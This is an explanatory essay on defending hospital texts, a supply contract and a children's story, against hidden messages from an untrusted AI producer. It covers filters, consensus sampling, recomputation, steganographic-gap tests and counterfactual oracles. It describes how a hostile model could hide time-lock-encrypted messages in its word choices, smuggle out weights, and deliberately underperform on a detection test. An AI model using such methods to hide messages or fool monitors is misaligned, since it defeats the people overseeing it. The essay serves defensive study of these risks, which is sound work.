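Some texts lose their value if anyone rewrites them. Suppose the hospital and Norvane have spent a month negotiating a supply contract that the producer drafted, and Norvane will sign only that text. The hospital also wants to keep the wording of the story about the rabbit who has its tonsils out, because children like how the producer tells it. At the rate measured for a chatbot's ordinary answers, the wording of a 2,000-word contract could carry about 7,000 bits, and a 1,000-word story about 3,500. The hospital can't remove those bits, but it can control how a text is made, what the producer gains from it and who reads it.

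### What a filter can miss

The simplest alternative to rewriting is a filter, which reads each text and either passes it on unchanged or blocks it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that no efficient filter can catch every harmful output if time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a calculation that takes little effort to set and a long time to solve, however many computers work on it. The standard design starts from two secret prime numbers. The setter multiplies them to get n, picks a starting number r and a number of steps t, and asks for

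r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after division by n. Take the primes 7 and 11, so that n is 77, and let r be 2 and t be 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, keeping the remainder each time: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The setter can multiply 6 by 10 to get 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 at once. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a way to skip the steps.

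A hostile model can use such a puzzle to hide a message. It encrypts the message with the puzzle's solution, so that the puzzle and the encrypted message together look like random digits. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each word, and the hostile model uses these digits instead. The result looks like the model's ordinary text, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model did. Anyone who spends enough time to solve the puzzle can read the message without sharing a secret key with the model.

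Letting the filter change the text may not help, because a hidden mark might survive every edit the filter is allowed to make. Ball and colleagues present this as a limit on filters that change prompts or outputs, but their theorem covers only prompts, and it assumes that such a mark exists. The same reasoning suggests a problem for outputs, because a user who insists on keeping most of the wording permits very few edits.

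These worst-case results show that somebody could build a model whose harmful outputs pass every efficient filter, not that ordinary models behave this way. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues call their models' behaviour contrived. They add that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of over $60 million from the Ethereum network.

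The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter works. It is consistent with a filter that stops 99% of ordinary mistakes, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. For example, a program can reliably block a contract that has no delivery date.

The proof also requires a text whose wording can vary enough to encode a puzzle, and naming one supplier out of eight allows far too little variation. With the 2,048-bit numbers common in cryptography, n and r alone take about 4,100 bits. By the rough estimate above, they would fit in the contract's wording but probably not in the story's.

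Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's inner workings cannot make it safe. Their standard of safety is stricter than most users need. A hospital, for example, may be content to catch most problems. But their conclusion is a good reason to use more evidence than the text alone provides.

### Letting somebody else choose or write

The hospital could ask the producer for sixteen versions of the story and have a nurse pick one. This gives the nurse 4 bits of choice but barely limits the producer, which can hide the same message in all sixteen. If only one version contained the message, a random pick would release it about 6% of the time. Picking the best version could be worse than picking at random, because a hostile producer would put the most effort into the version with the message.

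Taking less text from the producer is safer. If the producer supplies a 60-word outline and a trusted author writes the story, the producer's words can carry about 210 bits instead of 3,500. If the hospital asks ten questions about the plot and offers four answers to each, the producer's answers can carry only 20 bits.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) suggests doing the same with AI models. Large models would write short hints, and a small model that is unlikely to hide messages would write the text. The large models could also reject poor drafts. But a model that can choose among 64 drafts can hide up to 6 bits of information in its choice, so the hospital should limit the number of rejections.

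This approach assumes that the trusted writer is trustworthy, and the text can only be as well written as that writer can make it. It also has to happen before the text exists. If a hospital already values the producer's own sentences, it can't get them from another writer.

### Releasing only what several models would write

A hospital that doesn't fully trust any one model may still believe that most of a group are safe. Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for this situation. It releases a text only if several models could plausibly have written it. The user chooses the number of models k, the number s that they think are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The procedure then works as follows:

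1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a text.
2. Calculate how likely each model was to write exactly that text.
3. Release the text with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all k.
4. If the text fails, start again. After R failures, release nothing.

The second step is possible because a language model gives a probability for each successive word, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text.

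Suppose three models each write the last line of the rabbit story, which has only three possible endings. Models A and B are safe, while C always writes an ending with a coded message. The hospital doesn't know which model is hostile, and it sets s to 2.

| Ending | Model A | Model B | Model C | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbit eats ice cream | 60% | 39% | 0% | 59% |
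| The rabbit goes home | 39% | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| The coded ending | 1% | 1% | 100% | 3% |

For the coded ending, the two lowest figures average 1% and all three average 34%, so the procedure releases it only one in every 34 times it is drawn. With five rounds, the hospital gets the coded ending 2.3% of the time and no ending 8% of the time. If the hospital had picked a model at random, it would have got the coded ending 34% of the time.

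Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most

R × the average risk of the s safest models

which is 5% in this example. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to list the dangerous texts in advance. They also prove that the hostile models can affect the result by at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2.6 bits with five rounds.

If the hospital sets s to 1, the safety guarantee needs only one safe model, but a single hostile model can then block any ending by giving it a probability of zero. In the example, C does this to both innocent endings, so the procedure would never release either. The bound still holds, but after five rounds the hospital would have nothing 95% of the time and the coded ending the other 5%.

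To guarantee useful output as well, most of the models must be safe and must give similar probabilities to the same texts. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all texts, of the lower of their two probabilities. For A and B it is 79%. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 20%, the chance of getting no output after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. The hospital would need 22 rounds to bring that limit below 10%, which would raise the hostile model's possible influence to 4.5 bits. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that records the acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and uses them to identify the unsafe models.

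Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures. For each of 30 requests, two sources drew an ordinary picture and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its picture. The procedure never released a picture with a hidden number. With one round, it released nothing in 37% of cases, but with four rounds it always released a picture. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The third source was also certain to draw its own picture, which made it stand out.

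Independently trained language models usually overlap far less, especially on long texts. Suppose the other model would never write one in ten of each model's sentences, and the models otherwise agree perfectly. If each sentence were independent of the rest, their overlap on a 100-sentence story would be about 0.003%. The real figure could be higher, since models tend to continue a text in the style of its opening. The user can accept texts more readily, but making acceptance up to 2^L times as likely adds L bits to the possible leak.

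Consensus sampling also tends to reject original writing. A line such as "The lift hummed like a fridge with a secret" might come from only one model, and the procedure would almost always reject it. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the one brilliant model in a group could also be the malicious one. In a story, though, such lines may be the reason for using the producer.

Very short secrets can still get through. In a test on 64-bit strings, consensus sampling strongly suppressed 16-bit secrets but had little effect on one-bit secrets, because a safe source produces the right bit half the time by chance. The limit applies to each request separately, so leaks can add up over many requests. The procedure also can't help if the safe models share a flaw, as they might if they learned from the same data.

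### Recomputing the text

A user can also check where a text came from. A language model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers used to pick the words. If the hospital knows all three, it can repeat the calculation and see whether it gets the same text.

Suppose at one point in the contract the model gives "shall" a probability of 50%, "must" 30% and "will" 20%. A random number below 0.5 selects "shall", one between 0.5 and 0.8 selects "must", and one above 0.8 selects "will". If the recorded number is 0.62, the word should be "must". If the contract has "will" instead, somebody or something has changed the word.

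Computers round numbers slightly differently, so one machine might put the boundary between "shall" and "must" at 0.5000 and another at 0.5001. When the random number that selects the word falls between those values, either word is legitimate. An attacker can hide information in these rare cases without getting caught.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much room this leaves for an attacker who controls the server running a model and tries to smuggle out the model's weights in its ordinary answers. For a model with 30 billion parameters, their check would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

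Checking is typically three to ten times as fast as writing, because a model has to write one word at a time, while a checker already has the whole text and can process all the words together. The user can reduce the work further by checking a random sample. If the hospital checks 5% of its documents, it has a 95% chance of catching an attacker who alters 60 of them, but only a 5% chance of catching one who alters a single contract.

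The company that owns the model may not want to share its weights. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes three ways around this. The owner could repeat the calculation on a machine inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could repeat it inside one that the owner controls. The owner could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. Rinberg and colleagues cite hundreds to thousands of seconds per word or part of a word. The proposal is a design with a plan for a prototype, not a working system.

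Recomputation has a serious gap when the producer is the model itself. If a model learned in training to put a code in every contract, a correct recomputation will reproduce the code exactly. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee.

The check still helps with an untrustworthy model, because it limits what the text can depend on. If the declared input contains no patient files and the recomputed text matches, the text can't reveal what was in those files, unless the model learned it during training. The hospital should supply the random numbers, since an attacker who chose them could try many and keep the ones that produced the text they wanted.

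### Comparing two readers

A hidden message is useful only to somebody who can read it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) use this fact to measure hidden information without decoding it. They give the same text to a suspected receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know the code. Both do the same task with and without the text. If the text helps the receiver more than the sentinel, it probably contains something the sentinel can't read.

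Each reader's gain I is its score with the text minus its score without it. The steganographic gap is

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

and dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalized gap:

normalized gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

Suppose the hospital suspects that Norvane's AI agent can learn from the draft contract the highest price the hospital would pay. Without the draft, the agent and the sentinel each guess that price correctly 10% of the time. With it, the agent is right 70% of the time and the sentinel 25%. Their gains are 60 and 15 points, so the gap is 45 points. The normalized gap is 45/60, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the useful information is available only to Norvane's agent.

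The researchers had to create hidden messages for their tests because the models they studied weren't yet good at writing them unprompted. In one test, they trained models to track a coin through a series of flips while writing their reasoning in code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another also used "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

As the receiver, the model with four code words gained 52 points of accuracy from its own reasoning. A sentinel trained on only two of the words gained 37 points, so the normalized gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52, or about 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel trained on none of them and about zero for two copies of the same model, as it should be.

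The gap also grew when the team trained GPT-4.1 on more examples of a cipher, and it shrank when the sentinel had more reasoning time. So a large gap may only mean that the sentinel had too little reasoning time.

The measure depends on how useful a message is. A single bit that reveals a diagnosis could produce a large gap, while a long message about nothing important might produce none. The measure therefore suits cases where a limit on the number of bits is a poor guide to the harm.

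However, the hospital has to know what to test for. Anwar and colleagues encoded the words of some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers alone. Both readers could still solve the problems with it, so the gap on that task was near zero. The gap was large on a second task, which was to spot remarks in the text about being under evaluation. So a hospital that tests only for messages about its price limit will miss one about its patients.

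A text can also influence readers without a secret code. In another experiment, a model that summarized loan applications learned to use a warm tone for Welsh applicants and a cold one for English applicants. The gap wasn't positive, because the sentinel could read the tone as easily as the receiver could. So the method would not flag a story that made every child fond of Norvane.

A receiver that knows about the test can deliberately do badly on it. Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the sentinel's identity secret, so that the receiver doesn't know how badly to do. But a receiver that waits a month before using the information will still pass. The test also requires access to the suspected agent, which Norvane may not lend to the hospital.

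The same study offers a partial remedy for text that has to stay as it is. The team trained a paraphraser to bring out whatever the receiver could read and the sentinel couldn't, and this nearly eliminated the gap. A hospital could give its reviewers such a paraphrase and leave the original untouched. But the team tested the paraphraser only on the coin task, where they already knew the code.

### Rewarding the producer only when nobody reads the answer

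Another way is to give the producer no reason to influence its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody sees. Suppose the hospital asks how many gloves will tear next year:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer, perhaps one time in a hundred.
3. If the draw hides it, a sealed program waits a year, compares the answer with the real number and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
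4. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = E × S(F, o)

where E is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true number, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule. With a rule such as −(F − o)², the oracle does best by giving its honest average estimate. A manipulative answer gains it nothing, because people read the answer only when the reward is already zero.

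The low-bandwidth oracle needs a short list of safe answers, but this one can write at any length and answer several questions at once. However, the sealed program must be able to score the answers to every question. If the hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it must be willing to test the treatment in the cases where it never sees the answer.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which can differ from what happens when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the profit would have been 6 and the oracle correctly predicted 6, reading the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for answers nobody read, but not for those people read.

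Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since people who ask a question intend to read the reply. This matters for share prices but much less for the rate at which gloves tear, which doesn't depend on what anyone has read.

Other predictors can undermine the design too. If a second oracle answers the same question in public, its answer can influence the result even though the first answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking another oracle the same question after hiding an answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends asking about a world that contains no powerful AI systems. A sealed program couldn't score that answer because it couldn't observe such a world.

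Commenters in a forum discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, raised more practical objections. The sealed program has to resist tampering by an intelligent system that would benefit from it. Learning is slow if the draw rarely hides an answer. If it hides one in a hundred, 500 scored answers take 50,000 questions. The design doesn't reward harmful messages, but it doesn't block them either, so an oracle that is still learning could produce one by accident, and people would read it. As with the low-bandwidth oracle, this oracle's objective must also cover only its current answer, not the success of later copies.

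One commenter pointed to a related idea of Christiano's that could extend the method to prose. When the draw hides the producer's text, a trusted person does the same job and a program scores how closely the two texts match. If the draw hid one story in fifty, an author would have to write only one for every fifty the producer wrote. But the producer would learn to write like the author, so the hospital wouldn't get anything more original than the author's own work.

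### Fewer readers and later release

The hospital can also limit the harm a bad text could do by giving it to fewer readers, which makes it less likely that one of them knows the code for a hidden message. This works best when the hospital can name everyone who needs the text. It fails if the message's intended reader is on that list, and in a contract negotiation that reader is most likely Norvane.

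Delay helps when information loses its value over time. Rinberg and colleagues divide leaks into fast ones, which end before anybody can respond; intermediate ones, which take days or weeks and give staff time to step in; and slow ones, which take so long that the stolen model may be worthless by the end. The hospital's price limit can also lose its value. If Norvane has to name its final price before it sees the producer's draft, a limit hidden in the draft arrives too late to affect that price. A patient's diagnosis stays sensitive for decades, so delay wouldn't protect it.

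A trial release shows how a text works in practice. Ball and colleagues conclude that the only way to judge an output's harm is ultimately to release it into the world, which supports releasing it to a few people first. But small trials miss uncommon problems. If a story badly frightens one child in fifty, a trial with ten children has an 82% chance of missing it. The hospital would need about 150 children to bring that chance below 5%. A trial also can't reveal a problem with a clause that matters only if Norvane goes bankrupt.

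Experts can spot such a clause by reading it, along with missing exceptions, false claims and slanted emphasis, but they can't spot a code hidden in the choice between equally natural words. Their time is expensive, and two reviewers with the same training may overlook the same thing.

### The contract

Most of the ways a contract can hurt the hospital are visible in its text, so expert review matters most. The hospital can ask two lawyers to work separately through the same hypothetical disputes, including a bankruptcy and a partial delivery. If the lawyers reach different conclusions, the clause needs fixing, and both parties to the contract have to agree to the change.

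Hidden messages are easier to prevent before the negotiation than to find afterwards. The hospital should keep its price limit and patient files out of the producer's input and save the exact model, instructions and random numbers. It can then check the first draft by recomputing it, which leaves the wording unchanged. Later changes by human negotiators won't match the recomputed draft, so the hospital also needs a record of who made each one.

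Consensus sampling works better on separate clauses than on the whole contract, because safe models are more likely to agree on short, conventional text. With five rounds for each of 20 clauses, hostile models could affect the result by at most about 52 bits, compared with roughly 7,000 for unrestricted drafting. If the models can't agree on a clause, a lawyer writes it.

If Norvane won't lend its agent for a reader comparison, the hospital can use a copy of the producer as the suspected receiver, since a model may be able to read its own code. The hospital can ask the copy and an unrelated model to guess the price limit from the draft. A counterfactual oracle could estimate how many deliveries will be late, which would help the lawyers set the payments for late delivery, but it can't write the contract.

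The hospital could sign for three months and a single ward before committing to three years. That would test the delivery terms, but not the rules for ending the contract early.

### The story

The story is harder to protect, because the methods that limit the producer most also remove what makes the story good. An author working from an outline would write a different story. Several models would rarely produce the same thousand words, and the lines they had in common would probably be the dullest. The hospital could reward a counterfactual oracle for matching an author's version but not for comforting children, because it can't measure comfort if no child hears the story.

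Recomputation leaves every word in place and would show that nobody had tampered with the story after the model wrote it, but it wouldn't reveal a habit the model learned in training. Comparing readers is difficult too, because the hospital has no particular suspect and no obvious secret to test for.

The remaining option is to limit exposure, which suits this story well. The story doesn't depend on confidential data, so its producer doesn't need access to hospital records. A children's nurse can check it for frightening or false passages, such as a promise that nothing will hurt. The nurse can then read it to a few children with their parents present and stop if a child becomes upset.

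The hospital should also keep the file away from AI systems, which might respond to patterns that no child would notice. The ward needs only one printed copy for a nurse to read from.
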